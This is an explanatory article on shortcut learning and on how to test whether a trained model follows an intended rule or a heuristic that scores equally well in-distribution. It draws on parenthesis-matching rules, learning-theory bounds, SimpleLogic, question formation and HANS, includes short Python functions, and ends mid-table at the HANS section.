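# How to tell whether a model has learned a rule or a heuristic when both score the same

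## What rules, heuristics and in-distribution tests are

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning model gets right answers by a rule other than the one its designers meant it to learn. The two rules give the same answers on nearly all of the test, so the score looks the same whichever one the model learned, and they give different answers only when the inputs change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected many cases under this name. One was a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and combining that with the hospital's pneumonia rate gave reasonably good predictions. Its score on scans from the familiar hospitals did not reveal that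 it had learned little about pneumonia.

### Training and testing on examples

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train it on examples that each pair an input with a correct output, called the label. The network computes an output, a loss function measures how far that output is from the label, and an algorithm (usually some form of gradient descent) shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough repetitions, the outputs match the labels. The designers' intended rule affects training only through the labels, so any other function that reproduces the labels does equally well on the loss.

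A large network can also reproduce labels by memorising them. To detect this, practitioners split their data at random, train on one part and use the other as a held-out test set. A network that has only memorised its training examples fails on the held-out ones. A high held-out score is therefore good evidence that the network will do well on further data of the same kind.

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the process that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different process. A different process may yield new kinds of inputs or familiar inputs in new proportions. For example, if one training picture in ten thousand shows a cow on a beach, a test set made up entirely of cows on beaches is OOD, even if no single picture in it looks strange.

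Geirhos and colleagues built a toy case in which an in-distribution test cannot show which method a network has learned. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons were always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. Held-out pictures from the same source can therefore be sorted correctly by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other places, the network's accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to sort by location.

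Shape, location and pixel count are candidate rules, meaning fully specified functions from inputs to outputs that the model might be following. The intended rule is the one the designers want, here shape. A heuristic, or shortcut, is a candidate rule that agrees with the intended rule on most or all in-distribution inputs but differs from it elsewhere.

### Two rules for strings of parentheses

Rules about strings of parentheses make easier examples than rules about pictures, because nobody can write down "sort by shape" as an exact function. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses two such rules to study how trained networks extrapolate. Each rule takes a string of opening and closing parentheses and returns yes or no.

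Equal-count returns yes if the string has as many opening marks as closing marks. Nested returns yes if that holds and no closing mark comes before its partner. Formally, let n be the length of the string, and let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing marks among its first j marks. Equal-count requires o(n) = c(n). Nested also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

| String | Equal-count | Nested |
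|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes |
| `(()` | no | no |
| `)(` | yes | no |

The string ")(" passes Equal-count because it has one opening and one closing parenthesis. It fails Nested because, after the first character, it has more closing parentheses than opening ones. No string can fail Equal-count and pass Nested, because by definition every string that passes Nested also passes Equal-count.

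Of the sixteen possible strings of four marks, both rules return yes on two and no on ten. They differ on the remaining four: "())(", ")(()", ")()(" and "))((". These four are the disagreement set for that length, meaning the inputs on which the two candidate rules give different outputs. If the training and test data both leave them out, both rules get the same score on the other twelve. Li and colleagues did this with strings of up to 40 marks, so every training string satisfied both rules or neither.

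The two rules are very different, though. Of the strings with m opening and m closing marks, only one in m + 1 is properly nested, so at 40 marks about 95% of the strings that pass Equal-count fail Nested. The rules agree perfectly on the ID data only because of how the experimenters chose the strings.

An ordinary held-out test can expose some heuristics. First-symbol, a cruder heuristic that also appears in the work of Li and colleagues, answers yes whenever the string begins with an opening mark. It is right on every string whose correct answer is yes and wrong on about half of those whose correct answer is no, so it would score about 75% on data with equal numbers of each. Heuristics like Equal-count are harder to detect because they make no ID errors.

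### What training adds to the data

If the examples don't determine whether a model learns Equal-count or Nested, the outcome depends partly on chance. A training run starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so an experimenter can repeat a run exactly by keeping the same seed or get a new run by changing it. Li and colleagues used separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order so that they could vary one while keeping the other fixed.

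The rest is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning procedure to prefer some functions among all those that fit its data. The network that learned location in the star-and-moon pictures was fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer before. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter all over the picture, could not have taken that shortcut. The loss function and the training algorithm also affect which function is learned. *Stochastic gradient descent*, the usual algorithm, computes each adjustment from a small random batch of examples, and Geirhos and colleagues cite several results that it leans towards simple functions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task in which the true label depends on two inputs jointly (neither is any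 use alone), while a third, simpler feature happens to correlate with the label. It proves that when this correlation is as strong as it can be, the simpler feature inevitably dominates what the network learns. The theorem covers one small model, so it does not show that a network always learns the simplest available rule, and it is often unclear which rule is simplest for a given network.

Many of the networks discussed below are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or here single parentheses) and represents each as a list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. Within a layer, attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head assigns a weight to every position it can draw on, with the weights adding up to one, and returns the weighted average of the information there.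 For instance, a head that weights all the parentheses equally returns an average from which the network can compute whether there are as many openings as closings, which is all Equal-count requires. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on a much smaller set of new examples.

### Three claims about a model and a rule

"The model has learned Nested" can mean at least three things, and people often slide from one to another.

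The claim that a model has learned a rule can mean three things. The weakest version, the test-data claim, is that the model's outputs match the rule's outputs on the test data. The all-inputs claim is that they match on every input the rule covers, including inputs nobody has tried. The same-steps claim is that the model produces its outputs by following the rule's own steps.

A well-known puzzle in philosophy concerns the difference between the test-data claim and the all-inputs claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes Saul Kripke's example of a person who has only ever added numbers below 57. All of this person's past sums fit addition, but they fit "quaddition" equally well. Quaddition is a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 + 57, someone following addition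 should answer 125, and someone following quaddition should answer 5. Kripke wanted to know what makes it true that the person meant addition all along. His question is deeper than an engineer's, since an engineer can at least ask for 68 + 57 and check the answer.

Even if the all-inputs claim is true, testing a model's answers can't establish the same-steps claim, because different procedures can compute the same function. One clerk could check Nested by keeping a running count of openings minus closings and rejecting any string where the count drops below zero or doesn't end at zero. Another could repeatedly delete adjacent "()" pairs and accept the string only if nothing is left. Both clerks would give the same answer for every possible string.

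Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined boys at two Danish schools learning English, one school using an old-fashioned Latinate grammar and the other a streamlined modern one. He supposed that both grammars admit exactly the same sentences and that the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars then *fit* every boy's speech, because they describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned from it, because it shaped only their speech. Quine reserved guiding for people who know the rule and can state it. He doubted the idea, which he found in Noam Chomsky's linguistics, that native speakers are unconsciously guided by one grammar and not by another that yields the same sentences. He did not rule it out, but he demanded evidence other than which sentences a speaker accepts, since both grammars admit the same ones.

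The same-steps claim about a network falls in the middle ground that worried him, and for networks there is evidence of the kind he asked for. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which wraps round as on a clock face, with 59 numbers instead of 12. Their networks place each number at a point on a circle. Some then add the two angles, as one adds hours to a time of day (the Clock algorithm). Others take the midpoint between the two points, inside the circle, and work out which slice of the disc it falls in (the Pizza algorithm).

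For inputs a and b, Clock gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a fixed frequency. Pizza multiplies this score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The extra factor does not depend on c, and with 59 numbers it is never zero, so the two algorithms pick the same answer for all 3,481 pairs of inputs. But under Pizza, the winning score shrinks when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the scores. After they isolated single circles in one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

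Whether these count as different steps is open to dispute. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders (for example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13). In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a cluster of candidates, and the right answer is where the clusters overlap. They compare the two versions to a standard search procedure that one programmer writes with a linked list and another with a queue. A claim that the steps are the same is therefore indefinite until the level of detail at which they should match is specified.

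The three claims need different evidence. Held-out accuracy is evidence only about the test-data claim. To test the all-inputs claim, experimenters need the model's answers on a disagreement set. Those answers describe only that model, so experimenters have to retrain with new seeds to find out whether the same data and design could as easily have produced the other rule. Fine-tuning a model on a few new examples and watching how it extrapolates also tests the all-inputs claim, but more indirectly, by showing what kinds of function the model tends to learn. When a language model states its rule in words, the statement is a hypothesis about all inputs that anyone can check against the model's outputs. It is evidence about the model's steps only to the extent that it faithfully describes the computation. Experimenters can test the same-steps claim directly by reading and altering the network's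 internals. Internals can also provide evidence about the all-inputs claim, as when Li and colleagues used attention patterns on in-distribution strings to predict a network's answers on the disagreement set.

### Relative to an intention and to a range of inputs

Whether a function counts as a heuristic depends on the intended task, not on the function itself. If the task is to check that a text has not lost a parenthesis in copying, Equal-count is the intended rule. A network that learned Nested would then have the unwanted rule, even though Nested is more elaborate, and would wrongly reject ")(". Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution is intended is "in the eye of the beholder", but add that people often have clear expectations.

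Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) take the same view when grading answers in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They gave AI models puzzles that demonstrate a transformation of coloured grids and asked for the rule behind it. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed listing the least frequent colour codes in ascending order and taking the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. That rule correctly describes the demonstrations and happened to give the right output. Beger and colleagues labelled such rules "correct-unintended" and said they did not regard them as incorrect.

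The label also depends on the range of inputs. If a machine will only receive strings on which Equal-count and Nested agree, the difference between them is not worth testing for, and Equal-count takes less computation. Psychologists have long defended heuristics on related grounds. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) define them as efficient cognitive processes that ignore information. They mean a process in the mind, whereas the definition used here concerns only inputs and outputs. They review cases in which people's inferences are more accurate when they use less information, and ask in which environments a given strategy succeeds or fails. There is a related result for a simple statistical model. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) considers regularisation, which restrains how closely a model fits its training data, and proves that the setting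 with the lowest ID test error leaves the model relying to some degree on the spurious feature. Within the distribution, that feature carries information about the answer, so a model that ignored it would predict worse.

All of this holds only while new inputs come from the same process as the training data. Geirhos and colleagues say this assumption is rarely justified outside the laboratory, and a held-out set can't be used to check it because that set comes from the same process too.

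## Why equal accuracy leaves the rule undetermined

Let S be the disagreement set of two candidate rules, and let D(S) be the probability that an input drawn from the test distribution D is in S. The rules give the same answer outside S, so they are right or wrong together there, and their accuracies differ by at most D(S). If one of them is the intended rule, it is always right and the other is wrong on all of S, so the difference is exactly D(S).

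When D(S) is zero, the scores are equal however long the test is, because no test item comes from S. Training examples from outside S can't favour either rule, since both give them the same labels.

For example, there are 64 possible strings of six parentheses. Equal-count accepts the 20 with three openings and three closings, and Nested accepts only 5 of those: "((()))", "(()())", "(())()", "()(())" and "()()()". The rules differ on the other 15. If every string is equally likely, D(S) is 15/64, and a model that had learned Equal-count would score about 77% against labels from Nested. If the experimenter filters out those 15, as Li and colleagues did with their longer strings, 49 remain. Both rules accept 5 of them and reject 44, so a model that had learned either rule would score 100%.

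### When the disagreement is rare

Outside the laboratory nobody filters the data so neatly, and D(S) is more often small than zero. Write p for D(S). A random test of n items then misses S completely with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, the numbers come out like this:

| Test items | Expected number from S | Chance of missing S completely |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
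| 2,995 | 3 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 10 | under 0.01% |

If a heuristic and the intended rule disagree on a fraction p = 0.001 of inputs, a tester needs about 2,995 randomly drawn items for a 95% chance of including at least one where they disagree. Even then, the total score does little to show which one the model learned. A model that follows the heuristic scores about 99.9%, and so does a model that follows the rule but makes random errors on one input in a thousand. To tell them apart, the tester has to look at which inputs the models get wrong.

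Rare disagreement limits the learner as well as the tester. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that, with fewer than 1/(2p) training examples, every learner has at least one of the two candidates that it fails to identify at least a quarter of the time when that candidate is the right rule. For p = 0.001, that threshold is 500 examples. The learner fails because the training set may contain no examples from S, in which case the data can't distinguish the two candidates.

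They also give a pair of rules for comparing two whole numbers, each written with m binary digits. One rule answers yes if the left number is greater than or equal to the right, and the other answers yes only if it is strictly greater. The rules differ only when the two numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2^(−m) if all inputs are equally likely. When m is 32, that is about one input in 4.3 billion, and a random test would need nearly 13 billion items for a 95% chance of containing one. Yet the data seem ideal, because every possible input can occur and yes and no are about equally common. Both rules are also very simple. The training data have no gaps in their support, which are the usual explanation when a model fails on new inputs.

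### What a generalisation bound guarantees

Learning theory does supply guarantees about new inputs, and it is worth seeing what they cover. One standard version uses description length, the number of bits needed to write a rule down in some fixed language. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state it for a learner that returns the shortest rule consistent with its n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

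error on D ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where L is the length of the returned rule in bits. A rule of 1,000 bits that fits a million examples has an error of at most 0.07%, with 99% confidence.

The proof starts from the expression used in the table, (1 − p)^n, which is the probability that a rule wrong on a fraction p of D fits all n examples. This probability shrinks quickly as n grows, but one of the many wrong rules might still fit by luck, so the proof adds up the probabilities over all rules. The sum stays small because at most 2^k rules have a description of k bits or fewer. There are more long rules than short ones, so ruling out luck takes more examples when the rule is longer.

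This is a strong result for a user whose inputs will keep coming from D. It holds whatever D is, and the learner needs to see only a tiny part of the possible inputs. But the left-hand side measures only error on D. Equal-count and Nested both have zero error on the filtered parenthesis strings, so the inequality holds for both and rules out neither. Yang and colleagues describe the difference between two such rules as "invisible to the IID bound". IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", which means that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

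### Carrying the guarantee to other inputs

A guarantee about D does say something about another distribution Q if Q is close enough. Suppose that no input is more than C times as likely under Q as under D. Add up the Q-probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong. Each is at most C times the corresponding D-probability, so the total is at most C times the total under D:

error on Q ≤ C × error on D.

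This is the density-ratio bound. If C is 2 and the model errs on 0.1% of D, it errs on at most 0.2% of Q, so the test score is nearly as good a guide to Q as to D. If C is 500, the bound allows an error of 50%, the same as random guessing on a yes-or-no task.

The worst case can happen. Suppose one kind of input makes up 0.1% of D and half of Q, and the two distributions are otherwise alike. Inputs of that kind are 500 times as likely under Q. A model that gets all of them wrong and everything else right scores 99.9% on D and 50% on Q. The same inputs can occur under D and Q, so their supports are equal. Checking that the training data "cover" all the inputs the model will meet is therefore not enough, because the bound depends on how often each input occurs. If Q contains inputs that D never produces, as with the filtered strings, no finite C exists and the bound places no limit on the error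 under Q.

### Does a preference for simple rules help?

If training favors simple functions and the intended rule is usually simple, the learner's inductive bias may lead it to that rule even when the data don't distinguish the rule from a heuristic.

However, the simplest rule that fits may be the heuristic. Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule r that agrees with the intended rule f on every training input but has a shorter description length (|r| < |f|). This is narrower than a heuristic as defined here, which may have a long description. If any shortcut exists, a learner that always returns the shortest fitting rule will never return f.

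Their graph example shows how easily this arises. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and here two of the points are marked. In every training example labelled yes, the graph is a single ring with the marked points exactly opposite each other. In every example labelled no, the graph is two separate rings with one marked point on each. The intended rule is "the marked points lie opposite each other on one ring", which requires measuring distance. "There is a path between the marked points" is a shorter rule that also fits all the training data, but it gives the wrong answer when a connected graph has its marked points side by side.

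When there is little training data, the shortest rule that fits it can be a list of the correct examples. In one task from Yang and colleagues, a model must accept strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training data is all strings of up to four symbols, of which only "01" and "0011" should be accepted. A rule that accepts only those two strings may be shorter than one that compares the counts, but it rejects every longer string that it should accept.

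Which rule is shorter also depends on the language used to describe them. In a programming language with a built-in command for checking nested brackets, Nested might take fewer symbols to write than Equal-count. For a neural network, the architecture and training procedure determine the relevant language, so a rule that seems simple to a person need not be simple for the network. Gradient descent also isn't known to find the shortest rule in any language, so the argument about shortest rules isn't enough to predict what a real network will learn.

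Yang and colleagues trained small transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit. Some models used chain of thought, writing out their working and reading all of it before producing each new token. In six versions of the task, the experimenters planted a signal in the working that matched the answer throughout training. In one version, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final result, so the model could copy it. These models scored between 99.7% and 100% on new expressions like those in training. When the experimenters broke the link between signal and answer, accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the models gave the answer indicated by the signal on 70% to 99% of items.

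These signals were planted and unusually reliable, so the experiment doesn't measure how often natural data contain such reliable shortcuts. It does show that a network can rely almost entirely on a shortcut when it could also learn the intended rule. In the same experiments, a recursive model read only a fresh context for each subproblem, so it could not see the planted signal. It scored between 86% and 99.7% after the link was broken. A preference for simple rules did no harm there because the designers had kept the signal used by the simpler, wrong rule out of the model's input. The preference therefore helps when the intended rule is the simplest remaining one that fits, which requires either deliberate design or luck.

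### No free lunch

A function that fits all 49 filtered strings can answer yes or no on each of the 15 missing strings, so 2^15 = 32,768 different functions fit the data perfectly. Any set of predictions for the missing strings gets exactly half of them right on average across those functions. The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this result. Averaged over every possible way of labelling the unseen inputs, all learners do equally well, and on yes-or-no questions none beats guessing.

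This means that a learner that does better than chance on unseen inputs owes its success to an inductive bias that happens to suit the task. The argument doesn't prove that learning can't work, as people sometimes think, because nobody believes that all 32,768 functions are equally likely to be the intended one. Most of them are a jumble that no designer would want.

Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, describe a case where the learning algorithm's bias determines whether it can acquire the rule. A learner is trained on two-letter words, where doubles such as AA and CC are valid and words such as GA are not. No training word contains Y or Z. A person would presumably accept YY and reject YZ. Swapping Y and Z wherever they appear as the second letter leaves the training data unchanged, because neither letter occurs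 in them. If the algorithm also treats the two letters alike, then making this swap in both the training data and the test word cannot change the score. The swap turns YY into YZ, so the two words get equal scores, and the learner cannot have acquired the rule about doubles.

Tupper and Shahriari checked this with networks of one to three hidden layers, each trained from scratch 40 times on 24 doubles and 48 mismatched words. With one input unit per letter, the single-layer networks gave trained doubles such as AA an average score near 1 and gave YY about 0.3, no higher than mismatched words containing the new letters. Adding layers made no difference. The theorem does not apply to an algorithm that explicitly compares the two letters, because such an algorithm does not treat YY and YZ alike.

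György and colleagues use a similar symmetry to rule out an exception to their result about the two numbers. A learner that ignored its data and always returned "greater than or equal" would succeed whenever that rule was correct. But swapping the two numbers and flipping every label turns "greater than or equal" into "strictly greater". Because ordinary fully connected networks treat input positions and labels symmetrically, György and colleagues can show that these networks too need about 2^m examples to learn either rule reliably.

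### SimpleLogic: equal supports, different answers

The best-known demonstration with a language model is *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SimpleLogic, a collection of small deduction problems. Each problem lists some facts ("Alice is smart"), some rules ("If smart, evil") and a query ("Alice is evil"), and the model must decide whether the query follows. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives, which have no meaning beyond the rules. Its depth, from 0 to 6, is roughly the number of rules that must be chained to answer the query.

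Two samplers generated the problems. Rule-Priority picks facts and rules at random and then works out the answer. Label-Priority randomly assigns true or false to each adjective and then picks facts and rules consistent with those assignments. Both samplers can produce every problem in the space, and the correct answer to a problem never depends on which sampler produced it.

The model was BERT, an early transformer that reads a text and here gave a true-or-false answer. To rule out the excuse that it was too weak, Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand. In their construction, the first layer parses the text, and each later layer applies every rule whose conditions already hold, a procedure known as forward chaining. This hand-built BERT solved every problem up to depth 10. So the intended rule was among the functions that the network could compute. Training did not find it:

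| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
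| Both | Altered Label-Priority | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

At depth 6, the model trained on Rule-Priority problems got 95.5% right on new problems from the same sampler and 57.3% on Label-Priority problems. The last two rows show results for a model trained on both. It did well on both samplers, but when Zhang and colleagues adjusted Label-Priority slightly so that problems had more alternative proofs, its accuracy at depth 6 dropped to 55.2%, so training on both had removed one disagreement set but left others.

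BERT had partly learned to predict the answer from the number of rules. Adding rules can make a query provable but never unprovable, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "true", as 92.7% of Rule-Priority problems with 80 rules did. Zhang and colleagues then removed examples until the number of rules gave no information about the answer in problems with up to 80 rules. The original model's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this balanced set, which is good evidence that it had been using the number of rules. A model trained on balanced data reached 68.1% on Label-Priority problems at depth 6, up from 57.3% but still far below its score on problems from the sampler it was trained on.

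So the rule count was one heuristic among several, and removing them together takes far more data. Balancing a single value of one feature (15 facts) would have required at least 5.5 times as many raw examples. Fixing a second feature as well raised the multiple to 20, and a third raised it to about 56. Features like these follow from the logic itself, so collecting the data differently would not remove them.

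### What later models do on similar problems

BERT answered with no written working, and later studies changed that. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, first repeated the original experiment and got a similar result, 95.9% against 50.0% at depth 6. They then trained BART, a transformer of similar size that can generate text, to write out whole proofs. The version trained on Rule-Priority still did worse on the other sampler, scoring 63.4% at depth 6 compared with 78.1% on its own. But when BART had to produce only the next applicable rule, and an ordinary program applied it and updated the list of facts, overall accuracy was above 99.8% for every pairing of training and test sampler.

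György and colleagues nearly matched this result without the outside program. They trained a transformer on Rule-Priority problems with written working that applied one rule at a time and restated the known facts after each step. It scored 100% (to the precision reported) on Rule-Priority and 99.9% on Label-Priority. It is not settled why this succeeded where whole proofs had failed, because the two studies used different networks as well as different formats. A plausible explanation is that the number of rules in a problem helps a model guess the final answer but hardly helps it choose the next step, so a model trained on steps has less use for that number.

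These results refute the interpretation of SimpleLogic that transformers can't learn to deduce, but they don't change the argument about disagreement sets. György and colleagues point out that 99.9% is not exact, and a third sampler could concentrate on the examples the model still gets wrong.

*To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on similar problems with written working, then tested them on symbols that had never occurred in training. All the models did well on familiar symbols, but the standard design failed even when only the query was new. It had learned never to write the unused symbol, so it either skipped it or put a familiar one in its place. When every symbol was new, the network could also barely distinguish them, because the lists of numbers that represent unused symbols had drifted together during training. Holding those numbers fixed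 at their random starting values let the models handle new symbols, and adding a mechanism for copying symbols from the question improved accuracy further. This is the same problem as in the YY and YZ example, and the solution was again to change the learner.

Longer problems can also reveal a difference between models with equal accuracy. In a separate test with no planted signal, Yang and colleagues' chain-of-thought models got 99.6% right on the longest calculations within the training range, but 14.2% on calculations 1.5 to 2 times the training limit. The recursive models scored 99.6% on both. Written working therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that a model has learned the rule. Accuracy with written working carried over between two samplers that produce problems of the same size, but fell when the working ran past the lengths seen in training.

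Theoretical work is beginning to describe when training produces the step-by-step rule. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a simplified transformer trained on problems that require following a chain of links and rewarded only for correct final answers. It proves that the model learns to move forward along the chain one link at a time if the training data include enough easy problems. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the mechanism behind written reasoning in general as "theoretically underexplored".

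Experimenters have also begun to design problems with fewer superficial clues to the answer. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have models identify which of several conclusions follows from a shared list of facts and rules. Each conclusion has its own proof tree of the same depth, and the experimenters have invalidated a single premise in all but one of the trees. The total number of rules is the same for every option, so the heuristic BERT used doesn't help. Language models trained with rewards for correct answers still reached 90% accuracy at every depth tested. Doubling the depth roughly doubled the training needed when the rules were plain "if-then" statements, and multiplied it by about six in the richest logic. Training in the richest logic also raised average scores on eight outside tests of mathematics and general reasoning by up to 10.66 points.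 These gains are better evidence of a general method than the 90% accuracy, because Wang and colleagues measured that accuracy on problems from the same generator as the training data.

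## Building a test on which the candidate rules disagree

Random test items rarely fall in the disagreement set, so a tester who suspects a heuristic has to build items that do. The first step is to write each candidate rule as a function that a computer can run. For the parenthesis strings, a few lines of Python are enough:

```python
def equal_count(s):
    return s.count("(") == s.count(")")

def nested(s):
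    depth = 0
    for mark in s:
        depth += 1 if mark == "(" else -1
        if depth < 0:
            return False
    return depth == 0

def first_symbol(s):
    return s.startswith("(")
```

Writing a rule as a function requires specifying details that a description in words can leave out. For instance, "tell stars from moons by the number of white pixels" isn't a complete rule until someone chooses the cutoff between the two.

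The tester then generates inputs, runs every function on each one, and keeps those on which the functions differ. Random strings work well, since about 12% of all strings of 40 marks separate Equal-count from Nested. Random inputs would not work for György and colleagues' two rules for comparing numbers, where the generator has to make the two numbers equal on purpose.

With three or more candidates, every pair needs items that separate it. The four strings of length four on which Equal-count and Nested disagree show what can go wrong:

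| String | Equal-count | Nested | First-symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| `())(` | yes | no | yes |
| `)(()` | yes | no | no |
| `)()(` | yes | no | no |
| `))((` | yes | no | no |

A model that looks only at the first mark gives Nested's answer on every one of these four strings except "())(". A tester who had not listed First-symbol might conclude that the model had mostly learned Nested. Each string has only two possible answers, so no single string can separate all three rules. The test needs several kinds of string, including some like "(()", which only First-symbol accepts.

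The items should also match the in-distribution data in length, vocabulary and format. If the training strings have at most 40 marks and the test strings have 200, a wrong answer may come from the length rather than the rule.

If the test strings must use a new format, such as one with spaces between the marks, the tester adds control items in that format on which all the candidate rules agree. For example, all three rules accept "( )" and reject ") ) (". A model that fails these controls has trouble with the spaces, so its other answers are poor evidence about its rule. The controls need both yes and no answers, because a model that answers yes to anything unfamiliar would pass controls whose answers are all yes.

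Finally, the tester counts how often the model's output matches each candidate rule and how often it matches none. Accuracy measures only agreement with the intended rule. If accuracy on the disagreement set is 10%, the model could be following the heuristic on the other 90% or, if the task allows many different outputs, producing nonsense.

### Question formation

English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "does" or "can", to the front. "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" This example fits both Move-first, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and Move-main, the correct English rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, yet all of them learn Move-main, so they must have an innate bias towards rules based on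 sentence structure.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, used the same two rules to test what neural networks learn. The rules part ways when a relative clause, such as "who don't fly", follows the subject:

| Statement | Move-first | Move-main |
|---|---|---|
| the newts do see my yak who does fly | do the newts see my yak who does fly? | do the newts see my yak who does fly? |
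| the newts who don't fly do see my yak | don't the newts who fly do see my yak? | do the newts who don't fly see my yak? |

Both rules are easy to program for these sentences. Move-first scans from the left and takes the first auxiliary it finds. Move-main skips any relative clause attached to the subject and takes the next auxiliary. The experimenters generated all the sentences from a small grammar with 66 words, so a program can track where each clause begins and ends.

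The networks were trained on 120,000 sentences, each ending with a marker for one of two tasks: forming a question or copying the sentence unchanged. The training data contained no questions formed from statements with a relative clause on the subject, but the copying examples did include such statements. If they hadn't, the training data would have been consistent with a language in which subjects never have relative clauses, and a network's failures on the test might have come from the unfamiliar sentence type. Including them meant that the test combined familiar words, a familiar sentence type and a familiar task in a new way.

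Scoring whole questions was uninformative. Even the best design got only about 13% of the new questions exactly right, because the networks also dropped, repeated and confused words. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word, which is the auxiliary the network moved. They left out sentences in which both auxiliaries are the same word. They also left out sentences in which only one auxiliary agrees with the subject, since a network could pick the right one by checking for singular or plural. The sentences with two identical auxiliaries would make good controls, because both rules give the same first word.

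Their follow-up, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), compared more designs. Three were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and they differed only in the unit that updates the network's memory after each word. All three had a median score of 100% over 100 runs on new sentences of the training types. On the withheld type, they put the main auxiliary first 64%, 17% and 1% of the time. Individual runs of the first kind ranged from 17% to 90%. A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave a similar choice between a structural rule and a rule based on word order. Only networks that received each sentence's grammatical tree preferred the structural rule on both tasks, so a preference on one task doesn't establish a general preference for structure.

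Scoring only the first word shows which auxiliary the network picks, but not whether it carries out the rest of the rule. In the 2018 experiment, one network design usually picked the main auxiliary, and McCoy and colleagues examined its complete questions. Only 3% of them moved the main auxiliary and removed it from its old place, as Move-main requires, and 7% did the same with the first auxiliary. In another 24%, the network put the main auxiliary in front but deleted the other one, giving questions like "could his newt who giggle could swim". Neither candidate rule produces that mistake, and children learning English don't make it.

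The copying examples, which the original experimenters added to make a sentence type familiar, also have a large effect on which rule the network learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers on the same questions with different copying examples, using 50 seeds for each mixture. Every model reached 100% on in-distribution questions. When the copying examples included no relative clauses on subjects, none of the 50 runs learned Move-main. When all of them had such clauses, the models strongly favoured it. A result on this test therefore depends on the whole training set, including the parts unrelated to forming questions.

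### HANS

The question-formation data were artificial, and the experimenters had removed every example that could separate the rules. HANS, a test from 2019, looked for heuristics that models had picked up from ordinary data. The task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, trained four models on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 such pairs, and then tested them for three heuristics. Each assumes that a premise implies certain sentences made from its own words:

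| The premise implies | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT where the heuristic is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
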